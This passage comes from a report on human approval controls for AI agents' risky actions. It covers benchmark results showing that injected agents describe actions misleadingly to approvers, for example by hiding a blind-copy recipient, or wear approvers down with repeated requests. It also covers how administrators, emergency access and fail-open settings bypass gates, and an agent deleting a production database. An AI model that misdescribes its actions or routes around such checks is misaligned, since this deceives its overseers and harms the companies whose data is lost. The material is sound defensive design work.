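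The evaluation used 609 pairs of a user's task and a planted task from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can make an agent do something its user did not ask for. The agent requested the planted action while claiming to perform the user's task, and a simulated approver compared the description of the action with the user's task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% of the time when ASU generated it from the canonical action. All the attacks in that 3% were actions that ASU's rules allowed without asking anyone for approval.

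This approver is a program that compares every field perfectly, so it is better than any person. A second simulated approver believed the agent's text whenever it was on the screen. ASU's display includes the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, so the second approver did no better than before, and 54% of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the box reduced that to 5%.

An approver who sees only part of an action can also miss more attacks. A display showing only the payee and the amount, like a bank's, let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full display. The approver in this test was a simulation that sometimes missed details, and the agent described its actions honestly. Two fields describe a bank transfer fairly well, but not a deployment or an email with an extra recipient.

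The other experiment used 15 current language models from nine companies as approvers. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly unusual. In one attack, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, but refused it when shown the gateway's description, which listed both recipients.

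| Approver and measure | Agent writes the description | Gateway writes the description |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated approver that compares every field: attacks that succeed | 54% | 3% |
| Simulated approver that believes the agent's text: attacks that succeed | 54% | 54% |
| 15 language models: attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| 15 language models: harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model improved, and the weakest went from refusing 13% of attacks to refusing 90%. The hardest attacks to catch were plausible substitutions in plain view, such as one reasonable-looking value in place of another. The models missed 12% of these even with the gateway's description.

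The models refused 16% of harmless requests, which would be a serious drawback in daily use, but most of these refusals resulted from how the researchers built the test. They had replaced message contents with placeholders such as "<report placeholder>", which the gateway displayed and the models reasonably refused to send. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. Real requests will contain other oddities, so a company that introduces such a display should expect some extra refusals at first.

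The separate phone made no measurable difference, because the researchers never let the attacker tamper with the display on the agent's machine. The phone and that display gave the same result in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. Kodathala and colleagues argue for a phone from their threat model and proofs instead. A phone keeps the decision out of reach of code that takes over the agent's machine, and its passkey produces a signature that a third party can verify.

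None of these experiments involved human participants. The simulated approvers miss details at rates the researchers chose, and a language model that reads every line of a description is a poor guide to how a tired engineer would read it. The results show that an agent's description can hide information that a trusted description reveals, but the experiments did not test whether people would use that information.

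### When the approved file leads to other files

A deletion request can name its target completely, but a deployment is harder to specify fully because the command a person approves usually reads other files that determine what it does.

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives an example with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. Here is a simplified version of the repository.

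| File | What it does |
|---|---|
| deploy.yml | Runs the command "terraform apply" |
| terraform/main.tf | Loads the permissions module |
| terraform/modules/iam/main.tf | Sets the permissions of the deployed program |
| README.md | Describes the project to developers |

A reviewer approves deploy.yml, and the system records its digest. Before the deployment runs, somebody edits the permissions file to let the program write to a storage bucket it could previously only read. The digest of deploy.yml still matches, so the system accepts the approval and grants a permission the reviewer never saw.

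Hossen defines two properties that an approval can have. Let *A* be the set of files that the run is configured to read, and *S* the set of files whose contents the approval covers. The binding is *sound* if

*S* ⊇ *A*

so that no file the run reads can change unnoticed. It is *exact* if

*S* = *A*

so that, in addition, no unrelated change can cancel the approval. In the example, *A* contains the first three files. An approval that covers only deploy.yml is unsound. One that covers the whole repository is sound but not exact, because a corrected spelling mistake in README.md would cancel it. An approval of the first three files is exact.

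Terraform loads every file in a module's directory, so somebody could change the deployment by adding a file without touching the existing ones. A sound binding therefore has to cover the list of files in such a directory as well as their contents.

To cover a set of files with one digest, the system sorts them by path and computes

*d* = H(path₁, H(file₁), path₂, H(file₂), …)

#### How often this happens

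Hossen studied 20 public repositories in which a file that can be approved, such as a deployment workflow, leads to other files. For each repository, Hossen identified by hand the 2 to 44 files that the run reads, then checked up to 500 past commits, which are recorded snapshots of the whole repository. Of the 5,251 commits checked, 542 changed a file that the run reads, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged.

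All 296 were ordinary development, with no attacker involved. The count includes any changed byte, even in a harmless edit, so it measures how often an approval of one file would have gone out of date unnoticed, not how often this would have caused damage.

Repositories also vary widely around this average. One repository that deploys with Terraform accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Five of the 20 repositories had no such commits. Hossen selected repositories because their files lead to others, so the figure doesn't apply to software projects in general. A cautious estimate for such projects is that checking only the approved file misses between a third and two thirds of the relevant changes, close to Hossen's interval of 35.6% to 70.6%.

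Hossen also tried the attack on local copies of two repositories. In one, an edit outside the approved file let a deployed program write to a storage bucket. In the other, a similar edit removed the human approval required for high-risk changes. Both edits passed a check of the approved file but failed a check of the full set of files.

#### The cost in repeated approvals

Better coverage means asking people for approval more often. A standing approval is meant to last while the repository changes. The table compares four ways of recording one, each applied to the 5,251 commits.

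| What the approval covers | Sound | Exact | Commits that require a new approval | Relevant commits it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | No | No | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | Only if the run reads no other file | Only if the run reads no other file | 246 | 296 |
| The set of files the run reads | Yes, if the list is complete | Yes, if the list also has nothing extra | 542 | 0 |
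| The whole commit | Yes | Only if the run reads every file | 5,251 | 0 |

A team that makes 50 commits a week would have to renew a standing approval about five times a week if the approval covered the right set of files, and 50 times if it covered the whole commit. The actual number depends on the project. Repositories where a policy file reads its settings from other files needed a new approval for 20 of 1,034 commits, while those built from nested workflow steps needed one for 131 of 277.

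For a single deployment, it is better to tie the approval to the whole commit. The reviewer approves one commit and the system deploys it, so nobody has to work out which files matter. This would also fix the weakness in Salfeld-Nebgen's deployment example, where the tests, reviews and security scan might each refer to a different version. If every signed statement included the commit's identifier, the hub could check that they matched. The system must then run the same content it verified. Some workflows wait for a reviewer and then fetch the newest version of a branch, so they may run code the reviewer never approved.

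Coding agents commonly offer standing approvals, which let a user allow a command once and not be asked again. In the two agent programs that Hossen examined, such an approval matches the text of the command and does not cover any files.

#### Who decides which files count

Drawing up the list of files is harder than computing a digest. Hossen prepared 30 candidate lists, partly with a script, and then checked them by hand. Hossen kept 8 unchanged, corrected 12 and dropped the other 10, most of them because the list was impossible to complete.

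An agent that has read the repository can still leave files out of an approval record. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to produce approval records for four tasks. The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records, and 59 records covered every file they should have. But for one Terraform deployment, 16 runs produced five different file lists, and two of the records included no Terraform file at all, though they looked as valid as the rest. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better, but a reviewer still couldn't tell from the record alone whether its list was complete.

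The authority should therefore compute the digest itself and take the list from a source it can check. Terraform can save a plan that contains the configuration it will apply. A project can also keep a reviewed list of files in the repository, or the authority can cover whole directories and accept some unnecessary requests. Covering only the obvious directories could miss a relevant file, because in two of the three multi-file tasks, one was outside them.

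None of this covers what a run reads from outside the repository, such as downloaded packages, secrets or the current state of the cloud account. These inputs need their own controls, including fixed package versions and the preconditions that the UT Austin slides recommend.

### How many requests people can read

Binding each approval to an exact action can generate more requests than anyone will read carefully. People who see too many requests tend to accept them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. This undermines every technique described so far, because a person who taps "approve" out of habit still produces a valid signature on the exact action.

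Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes more likely to accept with each request in a session of ten tasks. Under their central assumption, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval and 35% when it asked about every action. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31%, mostly through actions it no longer asked about. Fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones covered the dangerous actions. The rate at which the simulated approver tires is a guess, and changing it changes which policy performs best. The simulation can't show how often people accept agents' requests in practice, which has to be measured in real people.

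An agent can also tire approvers deliberately. In the simulations, a compromised agent that kept sending requests always got one approved eventually. ASU allows one open request per session, limits how fast new ones can arrive, and blocks an agent after three refusals. With those limits, the agent still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, because each request it could still send was another chance for the approver to make a mistake.

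There are several ways to ask for approval less often. The UT Austin slides sort actions by consequence. Reading a log or editing a private copy of the code needs no approval, sending an email or deploying needs approval of the exact action, and deleting data needs approval from two people. Most of an agent's work would then need no approval. On AgentDojo's harmless tasks, ASU's rules produced an average of 0.75 approval requests per task.

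Another way is to let an approver tick "allow similar". In ASU, this creates a limited permission that the approver signs together with the action. It can leave an amount flexible up to a cap, but never the recipient, the account or the file path. The permission works only for one tool in one session, a limited number of times. In one simulated attack, this option reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero for an approver who reads but sometimes misses details. For a careless approver, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one tap also approved the later uses. A company should probably not offer this option for deletions of production data.

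Some agents now send their approval requests to a language model instead of a person. A model doesn't get tired, and the 15 models did well when given a trusted description, so a model could screen requests before a person sees them. But an agent's false description can mislead a model too, and a model can't replace the person where a company needs to show that somebody accountable agreed.

### Signed approval records

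When an approver signs the digest of an action with their own key, the signature can serve as evidence long afterwards. An auditor who has a trustworthy copy of the approver's public key can verify the signature without relying on the company's log. None of the ten agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited produces such a record.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a standard format for approval receipts. Each approver signs a short document that contains digests of the action and the policy that required approval, identifies the requesting agent and the service that will carry out the action, and includes a nonce and an expiry time. The receipt combines every approver's signed document with a record that the approval has been used and a proof that a public log contains it. Sensitive values, such as account numbers, can appear as hashes.

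Schrock is unusually explicit about what such a receipt cannot establish.

| Question | Can an outsider answer it from the receipt alone? |
|---|---|
| Did this enrolled key sign this exact action? | Yes |
| Which version of the policy applied? | Yes |
| Did the log include the approval? | Yes, if the outsider trusts the log's published state |
| Does the key belong to a particular person? | No, this depends on whoever runs the directory of approvers |
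| Has the company revoked the key since? | No, this needs a current check |
| Did another system use the same approval? | No, each system can only prevent reuse within its own records |
| Did the approver see the correct description? | Only in part, with extra evidence from the signing software |
| Did the approver understand it? | No |
| Was the action safe or lawful, and did it run as approved? | No |

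The extra evidence about the description can show that software the outsider trusts produced the text from the action, but not that the text reached the screen. In the Bybit theft, a receipt would have recorded valid signatures on the transaction that emptied the wallet, and only evidence of what the screen displayed could have revealed the problem.

The receipt is also only evidence, and it stops nothing unless some system requires it. Schrock considers the arrangement strongest when the system that performs the action, such as the storage service for a deletion, verifies the approval first. A check in a program in front of the storage service is weaker, because a caller can bypass that program by reaching the service another way.

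No such format is a standard yet. Schrock's proposal is an Internet-Draft by a single author, from a company named after the protocol. It had reached its twelfth version by August 2026 and expires on 10 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Unlike the agent identity draft by Kasselman and colleagues, it doesn't carry the name of an IETF working group. Schrock also refers to several competing or overlapping formats for recording agents' actions. A company that starts keeping signed approvals now may later have to convert them, so it should store the full canonical action and the public keys alongside them.

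## One deletion request under five arrangements

An agent at the car rental company is cleaning up storage and asks to delete a volume it takes to be unused. The volume holds the production booking database, so nobody who understood the request would want it to run. Whether it runs depends on the company's controls. The five arrangements below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

1. Broad token: the agent's environment contains a token that can delete any volume, as at PocketOS.
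2. Local prompt: the agent has the same token, but its own program pauses and asks the user before each deletion.
3. Plain gateway: a gateway in another cloud account holds the only everyday credential for deleting volumes. It looks up the volume, describes the deletion on a web page and waits for the operations manager to log in and approve.
4. Attested gateway: the same gateway runs on an attested machine, and a key service releases the credential only to the measured code. The gateway accepts requests from one named pipeline, and the agent works outside that pipeline. The manager still approves by logging in.
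5. Signing device: the attested gateway also requires a signature on the digest of the deletion, made by a phone that belongs to the manager and that no agent can use.

In the table, "runs" means that the company loses the volume.

| What goes wrong | Broad token | Local prompt | Plain gateway | Attested gateway | Signing device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is mistaken | Runs | Runs unless the user notices | Runs unless the manager notices | Runs unless the manager notices | Runs unless the manager notices |
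| Text the agent read has steered it | Runs | Runs unless the user doubts the agent's explanation | Runs unless the manager notices | Runs unless the manager notices | Runs unless the manager notices |
| An attacker controls the agent's host | Runs | Runs | Runs if the attacker can also use the manager's login | Runs if the attacker can also use the manager's login and get a request into the pipeline | Runs only if the manager agrees on the phone |
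| The gateway's administrator is dishonest | No gateway | No gateway | Runs | Runs if the administrator can change the key policy or the stored approvals | Runs if the administrator can change the key policy or the list of approvers |
| Somebody tampers with the pipeline's inputs | No pipeline | No pipeline | No pipeline | Runs unless the manager notices | Runs unless the manager notices, and a change after approval has no effect |
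| The reviewer is careless or colludes | No reviewer | Runs | Runs, and the log names an account | Runs, and the log names an account | Runs, and the signature points to the manager's phone |
| The provider is dishonest | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs, and the provider can forge the attestation | Runs, but the provider cannot forge the manager's signature |

### What each addition changes

The local prompt gives the user a chance to notice a mistake. It helps less when planted text has steered the agent, because the agent usually writes the explanation that the user reads. It doesn't help at all against an attacker on the agent's host, because the token is still available there.

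Moving the credential to a gateway makes the largest difference. An attacker who takes over the agent's host can then only request the deletion, unless they also control the computer the manager uses to approve it. That is a real possibility in a large organisation. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, that approvers often use the same centrally managed workstations, and that the more alike these are, the more of them one attacker can probably take over. The gateway's administrator also becomes a new risk, because they can alter its code or invent an approval.

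Attestation mainly changes the administrator's row. An administrator who runs altered code can no longer get the credential, but the measurement covers the gateway's program, not the database where it stores approvals. If the program trusts unsigned entries in that database, an administrator who can write to it can forge an approval without altering the program. The administrator could also change the key policy, which brings back the administrator regress.

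The named pipeline limits the ways a request can arrive, but it adds a new way for the request to go wrong. If somebody edits the file that lists the volumes to delete, the pipeline submits a deletion request for the wrong volume under a genuine identity.

The signing device closes the gap in the stored approvals, because the measured code can require a signature that no database entry can replace. Taking over the manager's laptop is also no longer enough to approve the deletion. The first two rows stay the same, since the manager still has to realise that the volume is in use. The manager is more likely to realise this if the phone shows "production booking database, attached to two servers", but a web page with the same words would also help.

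None of the five arrangements stops a reviewer who approves carelessly or dishonestly. A second reviewer might, if they feel able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who is uncomfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager or from somebody standing over their desk. They consider multi-party approval of little value in a company where people can't say no, and suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards or having somebody independent audit a share of all approvals.

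Google combines the two kinds of protection differently. For very risky operations, the requester confirms the request on a hardened phone, and a second person can approve it on an ordinary web page. The phone protects against an attacker who has taken over many workstations, and the second person protects against a dishonest colleague. Barrett and colleagues judge this a very strong defence for relatively little organisational effort. However, a central service signs the approval after the phone's owner has acknowledged the request, so the production system has to trust that service, which it would not have to do if the phone made the signature.

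### Which checks are independent

The signing-device arrangement has at least five checks, but several of them may depend on the same company or administrator.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to find out. They work for a security company and apply the method to its product, but the method is general. An analyst lists every route by which the action could happen, including updates, recovery procedures and overrides. For each route *w*, the analyst writes down Req(*w*), the set of parties whose cooperation it needs, and counts parties under common control as one. A group *X* can cause the action if

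Req(*w*) ⊆ *X* for at least one route *w*

The analyst then discards every sufficient set that contains a smaller one. In Wu and colleagues' example, a signing appliance normally needs both the party that issues commands and the party that runs the appliance's final check. But an administrator can install maintenance firmware that signs without that check. The smallest sufficient sets are therefore {commander, checker} and {administrator}, so the administrator alone can make the appliance sign.

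For the booking database under the signing-device arrangement, the list might be:

- {requester, manager}
- {requester, administrator of the approver list}
- {administrator of the key policy}
- {holder of the emergency credential}
- {cloud provider}

The attested gateway and the signed digest strengthen only the first of these. The last three each have a single member, so a company that has just bought phones for its approvers would gain more from requiring two people for any change to the key policy. This analysis depends on a complete list of routes, and Wu and colleagues accept that their method can't reveal a route the analyst forgot.

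They also point out that three approvers in one trust domain can satisfy a three-approver rule while adding only one independent party. The same applies to technical checks. If one cloud provider attests the gateway, runs the login service and stores the log, an auditor who receives matching evidence from all three is still relying on that provider alone.

| Addition | Who could falsify or undo it | Independent of the cloud provider? |
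|---|---|---|
| Gateway in another account | Its administrators and those of the whole cloud organisation | No |
| Attestation signed by the provider | The provider, while an administrator of the key policy could make it irrelevant | No |
| Manager's login through the provider | The provider and the login service's administrators | No |
| Log stored with the provider | The provider and the log account's administrators | No |
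| Pipeline identity from another company | That company and anyone who can edit the workflow or the trust rule | Partly, because the gateway that checks it runs at the provider |
| Signature from the manager's phone | The phone's maker and whoever enrols approvers | Yes, if the company also keeps the public keys elsewhere |

A gateway in a separate account is well separated from the agent, but not from the cloud organisation's administrators, who are easy to overlook. They control the management account, which sits above the customer's other accounts. AWS's *Break glass access* explains that this account provides emergency access to the others.

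Adding another company is not always an improvement. O'Reilly's *Identity and Access Management*, a book chapter on cloud security, advises customers who already trust a provider to rely on it as much as possible and avoid trusting anyone else. This is good advice when the second company could do damage by itself, but bad advice when both companies have to agree before anything happens. If each company has an independent 1% chance of being dishonest or compromised, there is a 1.99% chance that at least one of them is and a 0.01% chance that both are.

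A second company can't stop a dishonest provider from destroying the disk, because the provider can do that even if the gateway refuses the request. But the second company can keep a copy of the log and of the approvers' public keys, which would make it possible to show that the manager never approved. For a deletion, an outside copy of the evidence is probably more useful than an outside verifier.

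### Delay, outages and updates

The automated steps add little delay. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a test of 2,500 requests through a gateway for agents' changes to infrastructure, without hardware attestation. A check against fixed rules typically took 1.84 milliseconds, and a check by three automated validators took 185 milliseconds. Verifying the certificate just before the action took 0.15 milliseconds. The test ran on a single workstation with simulated targets, so a real deployment would be slower. Based on the Proof-of-Guardrail experiments, attestation evidence might add a tenth of a second.

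The manager's approval adds far more delay, from a minute to overnight. A gateway designed by He and Yu reduced this delay by sending only the riskier requests to people, which cut human approvals by 68.2% compared with a queue where people review everything. It assigned the same level of scrutiny as human experts to 96.8% of requests, and its rate of unsafe admissions was 0.4%. That error rate might be tolerable for restarting a server but is too high for deleting a production database, so a person should review every such deletion.

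Outages are a bigger concern than delay. A deletion under the strongest arrangement needs the pipeline, the gateway, the key service, the login service and the phone's connection to work at the same time. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available

0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5%

of the time. The gate is then closed for about 44 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single service. When it can't verify something, it should refuse. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design for controlling agents' access, makes the same demand of the policy service that several enforcement points share, since a failure there affects them all.

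Refusing a deletion during an outage does little harm, because an unused volume can wait until Monday, but the harm is much greater if the company uses the same gate for repairs. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, protects its own infrastructure with its own access products. After its global outages of 18 November and 5 December 2025, it acknowledged that a network-wide failure of those products would cut off the routes its engineers need to fix them. It has since built backup authorisation for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare also decides for each service whether it should respond to a failure by continuing with the last configuration that worked, continuing with reduced functions, or stopping. A company could likewise let its gate refuse deletions during an outage while keeping a separate route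 open for rolling back a bad deployment.

An update can also block requests if an engineer patches the gateway and nobody adds the new measurement to the key policy. Removing the old measurement too early is more dangerous, because a gateway still running the old version may keep using the credential it has in memory and fail only when it restarts, perhaps weeks later during an incident. It is safer to keep the old measurement until the new version has handled a harmless test request and the old version has stopped running.

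An approval can also remain in force after the conditions behind it have changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, numbers each state of an agent's authority. In one example, a trading order approved under state 41 is waiting in a queue when new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and starts state 42. The enforcement point then rejects the order and requires a new decision. Similarly, when the rental company withdraws a flawed gateway version, it could cancel every deletion that the version had approved but not yet carried out. The manager would then have to approve some requests twice.

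### Emergency access

Staff sometimes have to change production while the gate is down, or because the gate has broken. Companies therefore keep a way to bypass the normal checks, called *break-glass* access after the glass over a fire alarm.

Engineers sometimes need break-glass access because normal authorisation can fail. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes an outage of the login provider that locks engineers out of the clusters they need to reach to fix it. Strict approval rules can cause a lockout even without an outage. Microsoft warns that if every top administrator needs approval before using their powers, and no approver is currently active, no one can approve the requests.

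Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts for its Entra login service. These accounts should permanently hold the highest role and be exempt from any access policy that could block them. They should use a different login method from the everyday accounts, preferably passkeys, with the credentials kept in fireproof safes at separate locations. Every login should trigger an alert and a later review, and staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google allows one form of emergency access only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security.

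AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends a separate account for emergencies, with its roles created in advance and an alert for any activity outside a declared incident. Where appropriate, colleagues or managers should approve each use, at any hour. AWS says emergency administrators can each have their own user, which shows who logged in but leaves more long-lived passwords to maintain, or they can share one. If they share, the company has to check its password vault's log to find out who took out the password.

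Two of the common mistakes that AWS lists for emergency access matter most here. One is an emergency route that depends on the same systems as the normal one. Some dependence is hard to avoid. One fallback that AWS offers for failures of its own login service still needs the customer's outside identity provider to be working. The other mistake is using the emergency route routinely because staff find it easier to make a change directly than to send it through the pipeline. Some Google teams discuss each week's emergency access at a team meeting, where colleagues can tell whether it was needed. Frequent use for the same task often means that the normal tools lack something.

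An emergency route can become the weakest part of an arrangement. If one person can open the safe and log in with full powers, that person can delete the booking database, however good the attestation and the phones are. An alert helps little when a deletion takes nine seconds. The records may also be poor, because a log entry for an open-ended session does not show what the person did in it.

He and Yu call emergency access a critical threat. They would still send urgent changes through the gate, with narrow permissions, short-lived certificates and a compulsory review afterwards. That is a sensible way to handle urgent changes, but it can't help when the gate itself has failed.

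A simpler answer for this request is to leave deletion out of the emergency role. Engineers in an emergency need to restart servers, roll back deployments and repair login settings, but they rarely need to destroy a volume. The company can require two people, each with access to a different safe, to restore the deletion permission. This works only if the role cannot extend its own permissions.

### Delayed deletion and isolated backups

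All this machinery tries to stop a bad deletion from running. The company could instead make sure that a bad deletion does little harm.

A delay keeps the volume recoverable for some days after the request. Microsoft's *Secure your backups, not just your data* applies the same idea to backups, which should survive for a minimum period even when an authenticated user asks to delete them. Isolation goes further. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests blocking every request to delete or alter a backup once it exists. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2026) describes storage from AWS, Azure and Google that works this way, so that no person or process can change the data.

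With such a backup, the company can recover from nearly every failure in the table, including a confused agent, a dishonest administrator and a manager who approved without reading. The exception is a dishonest provider, and a copy with a second provider protects against that. By this measure a locked backup does better than the signing device, which still fails when the reviewer is careless.

Backups have their own drawbacks. The company loses any bookings made since the last copy, and the site may be down for hours during the restoration. Storage costs money, and a locked copy keeps personal data that the company may later have to erase. Somebody also has to test the restoration, because otherwise the company may not discover that a backup is unreadable until it needs it.

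Good backups make it much harder to justify an elaborate gate. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a wrong deletion, *q* the share of wrong deletions that the gate stops, and *L* the loss from each. The gate then saves

*p* × *q* × *L*

a year. With invented but plausible figures of *p* = 2%, *q* = 90% and *L* = $5 million for a database with no backup, the saving is $90,000. If a locked backup reduces the loss to $50,000, the same gate saves $900. The attested machine alone might cost more than that, before anyone has spent an hour maintaining key policies.

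A small company should therefore start with a delay, a locked backup and a token with narrow permissions. It can also forbid agents from ever deleting production databases, which He and Yu give as an example of a sensible limit. People delete such databases so rarely that the rule would cause almost no inconvenience.

The stronger arrangements are worth their cost when a backup can't reduce *L*, as with a payment, a malicious software release or a permission change that exposes customers' records. Attestation and signed approvals also make sense when an outsider requires proof from the company, such as a bank that needs evidence that no single administrator could have erased its transaction records.

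The delay and the backups depend on settings, and changing those settings is a privileged action. Anyone who can shorten the delay to zero, or stop new backups and wait for the old ones to expire, can make the next deletion permanent. Even a company that lets agents delete ordinary volumes under a seven-day delay has good reason to put these settings behind its strongest gate. They change perhaps twice a year, so slow approvals and an occasional outage of the gate would hardly matter.

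## Controls available for production changes in 2026

The rental company would not have to build its whole gate, because cloud providers and code-hosting platforms already sell controls that make a production change wait for another person's approval or for a signature. Depending on the product, the approval can cover a single operation, a particular piece of software, or a colleague's use of a powerful role for a few hours.

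### Multi-party approval at AWS

AWS launched multi-party approval on 17 June 2025 for customers who manage several accounts together (AWS, 2025). The customer names a team of approvers and sets how many must approve a protected operation. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes the procedure.

1. Somebody requests a protected operation. AWS checks that they have permission for it and puts it on hold.
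2. AWS emails the approvers a link to a portal that shows the operation, the time, the requester, their account and region, and any comments they added.
3. The approvers accept or reject the request. AWS counts silence as a rejection.
4. Once enough approvers have accepted, AWS runs the operation with the requester's permissions. If the requester has lost those permissions in the meantime, nothing runs.

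Each approval therefore applies only to one waiting operation. However, the approvers don't sign a digest of the operation, so only AWS's systems record which operation they approved, and an auditor has to trust those records. If an agent made the request, it also wrote the comments, so approvers should be as wary of them as of any other description by an agent.

The service's main weakness is its limited coverage. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists seven protected operations, four for backup vaults and three for a service that manages encryption keys for card payments. AWS (2026) added the payment service on 30 April, so a customer can now stop an employee who has permission to import a root certificate from doing so alone. The list does not include deleting a disk volume, changing a role's permissions or deploying code.

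For backups, the team mainly controls who may restore data. The service works with what AWS calls logically air-gapped vaults, which hold backups under extra protection. If an attacker takes over the company's main account, the team can let a clean account restore from the vault. This could have shortened the recovery over the weekend after the PocketOS deletion, though it would not have prevented the deletion.

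One administrator can't remove the control alone. Detaching a team from a vault requires that team's approval, and so does changing the team's members or threshold or deleting the team, according to AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval* (2026). AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* also recommends managing the team in a second organisation that the company uses only for recovery. An administrator of the main organisation should then have no power over the approvers' logins, which removes one easily overlooked way around the control.

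Approval teams can exist only in AWS's Northern Virginia region, which makes that region a common point of failure because vaults everywhere else depend on it for approvals. Approvers can also become unavailable. Since March 2026, customers have been able to run test approvals to find approvers who have left or stopped responding, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026).

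Snowflake, a company that hosts business data, released a similar control on 4 August 2026. According to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026), a second person must approve critical account operations, such as turning off multi-factor authentication or managing certain encryption keys. The protected operations include changes to the approval settings, so a customer who turns on that protection avoids one form of the administrator regress.

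### The emailed code

In February 2026, AWS began to require approvers to confirm each vote with a six-digit code sent by email. Approvers have ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. AWS (2026) says it added the code because administrators of IAM Identity Center, the AWS service through which approvers log in, could otherwise reset an approver's credentials and vote in their place. On 27 May, AWS (2026) announced the code requirement for votes on backup vaults and applied it automatically to existing and new requests.

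AWS introduced the emailed code to stop dishonest administrators. Breckenridge and colleagues found that emailed codes give no protection against a different threat, an agent that controls the approver's computer, and NIST prohibits emailed codes for logins. A passkey would not by itself stop a dishonest administrator, because an administrator who can reset an approver's login can often enrol a new passkey as well.

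The code helps if somebody else runs the company's email, but adds little if the same administrator can read the approver's mail or change the address to which AWS sends the code. It also doesn't show that the approver saw the right request. A company whose approvers work alongside agents could make approvals safer by having them open the portal and their email only on a phone that no agent can use.

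### Temporary roles at Google and Microsoft

Google Cloud and Microsoft each offer a service that gives people powerful roles for a limited time. In Google's Privileged Access Manager, an administrator defines which roles someone may request, for how long, and who must approve. The requester can ask for a smaller set of roles or resources. The service removes the role when the time is up. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes two successive levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each.

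Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) works much the same way for roles in Entra, its login service, and Azure, its cloud platform. According to Microsoft, a role can stay active for one to 24 hours, and approvers have 24 hours to answer a request. PIM cannot require two approvals for an Entra role. If a customer names several approvers, the first answer decides the request.

In both services, an approval covers a role rather than a specific change. Suppose a database administrator at the rental company asks for four hours of access to investigate a storage fault, and the operations manager approves. If the role includes deleting volumes, an agent working in the administrator's session could delete the booking database during those four hours without another request. PIM can require multi-factor authentication before someone activates a role, but Microsoft asks for it only once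 per session, so the check doesn't show that the person made this particular activation request.

Google also lets customers name programs and AI agents as approvers, for example to check that a request matches an open support ticket. This is convenient for routine access, but an "approved" entry in the log then doesn't mean that a person agreed. A company that wants human approval has to name only people as approvers. Microsoft is stricter, at least for access to groups. Accounts used by programs can't approve requests, and people can't approve their own (*Approve activation requests for group members and owners*).

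An administrator with the right permissions can easily bypass either service. In PIM, anyone with the Privileged Role Administrator role can change the approval rules for Entra roles. Google's service adds temporary entries to the ordinary access policy, so anyone who can edit that policy directly can grant the same role without requesting it. Misconfiguration is also common. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) includes weak PIM configuration among the problems the firm's testers see in real companies.

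Temporary roles are still much better than permanent ones. Google's service accepts requests from agents, so an agent could have permission to alter a database only for the hour of a migration.

Microsoft previewed a related product, Entra Agent ID, in May 2025. It gives agents their own identities in a company's directory, so the company can distinguish an agent from the person it works for in access rules and logs.

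### Deployments and package releases

Deployment controls come closer to approving an exact change, because a digest can identify the software. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization checks container images before admitting them. Before a deployment, each required signer, which can be a build system or a person such as a tester, signs a record of the image's location and digest. The service then blocks any image that lacks the signatures its policy requires. It works with Google Cloud's Kubernetes service, Cloud Run and some customer-owned hardware.

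Google calls these signed records attestations, but they contain no evidence about the machine that built or runs the software. They also cover only the image, so somebody could deploy an approved image with different settings or wider permissions and the signatures would still be valid.

An emergency override lets a caller deploy an image that the policy blocks. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* states that the service logs every use, and Google Cloud asks for a written justification on Cloud Run. These records help with later review but don't stop the deployment, so a company that lets agents deploy software should restrict the override separately. It should also set an alert for Google Cloud's "fail open" log entry, which shows that an image was allowed because the checking service was unavailable or too slow.

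GitHub's deployment environments can make a job wait for a reviewer's approval before it changes production. A repository's owners can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and one approval is enough. They have to turn on a separate setting to stop people from approving their own deployments, and repository administrators can bypass the reviewers unless the owners forbid it. The approval applies to a workflow run at a particular commit, but what the job downloads while it runs can still change after approval.

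Trusted publishing, which npm and the Python Package Index (PyPI) both offer, verifies only the pipeline. Neither registry requires a person to approve the release, though both let a package's owners require a particular GitHub environment, which can have reviewers. A reviewer would probably not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the release looked like an ordinary fix.

The table compares these released products with the attestation conditions in AWS KMS and with the prompts in coding agents.

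| Control | What it verifies | Does approval cover the exact change? | What it covers | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
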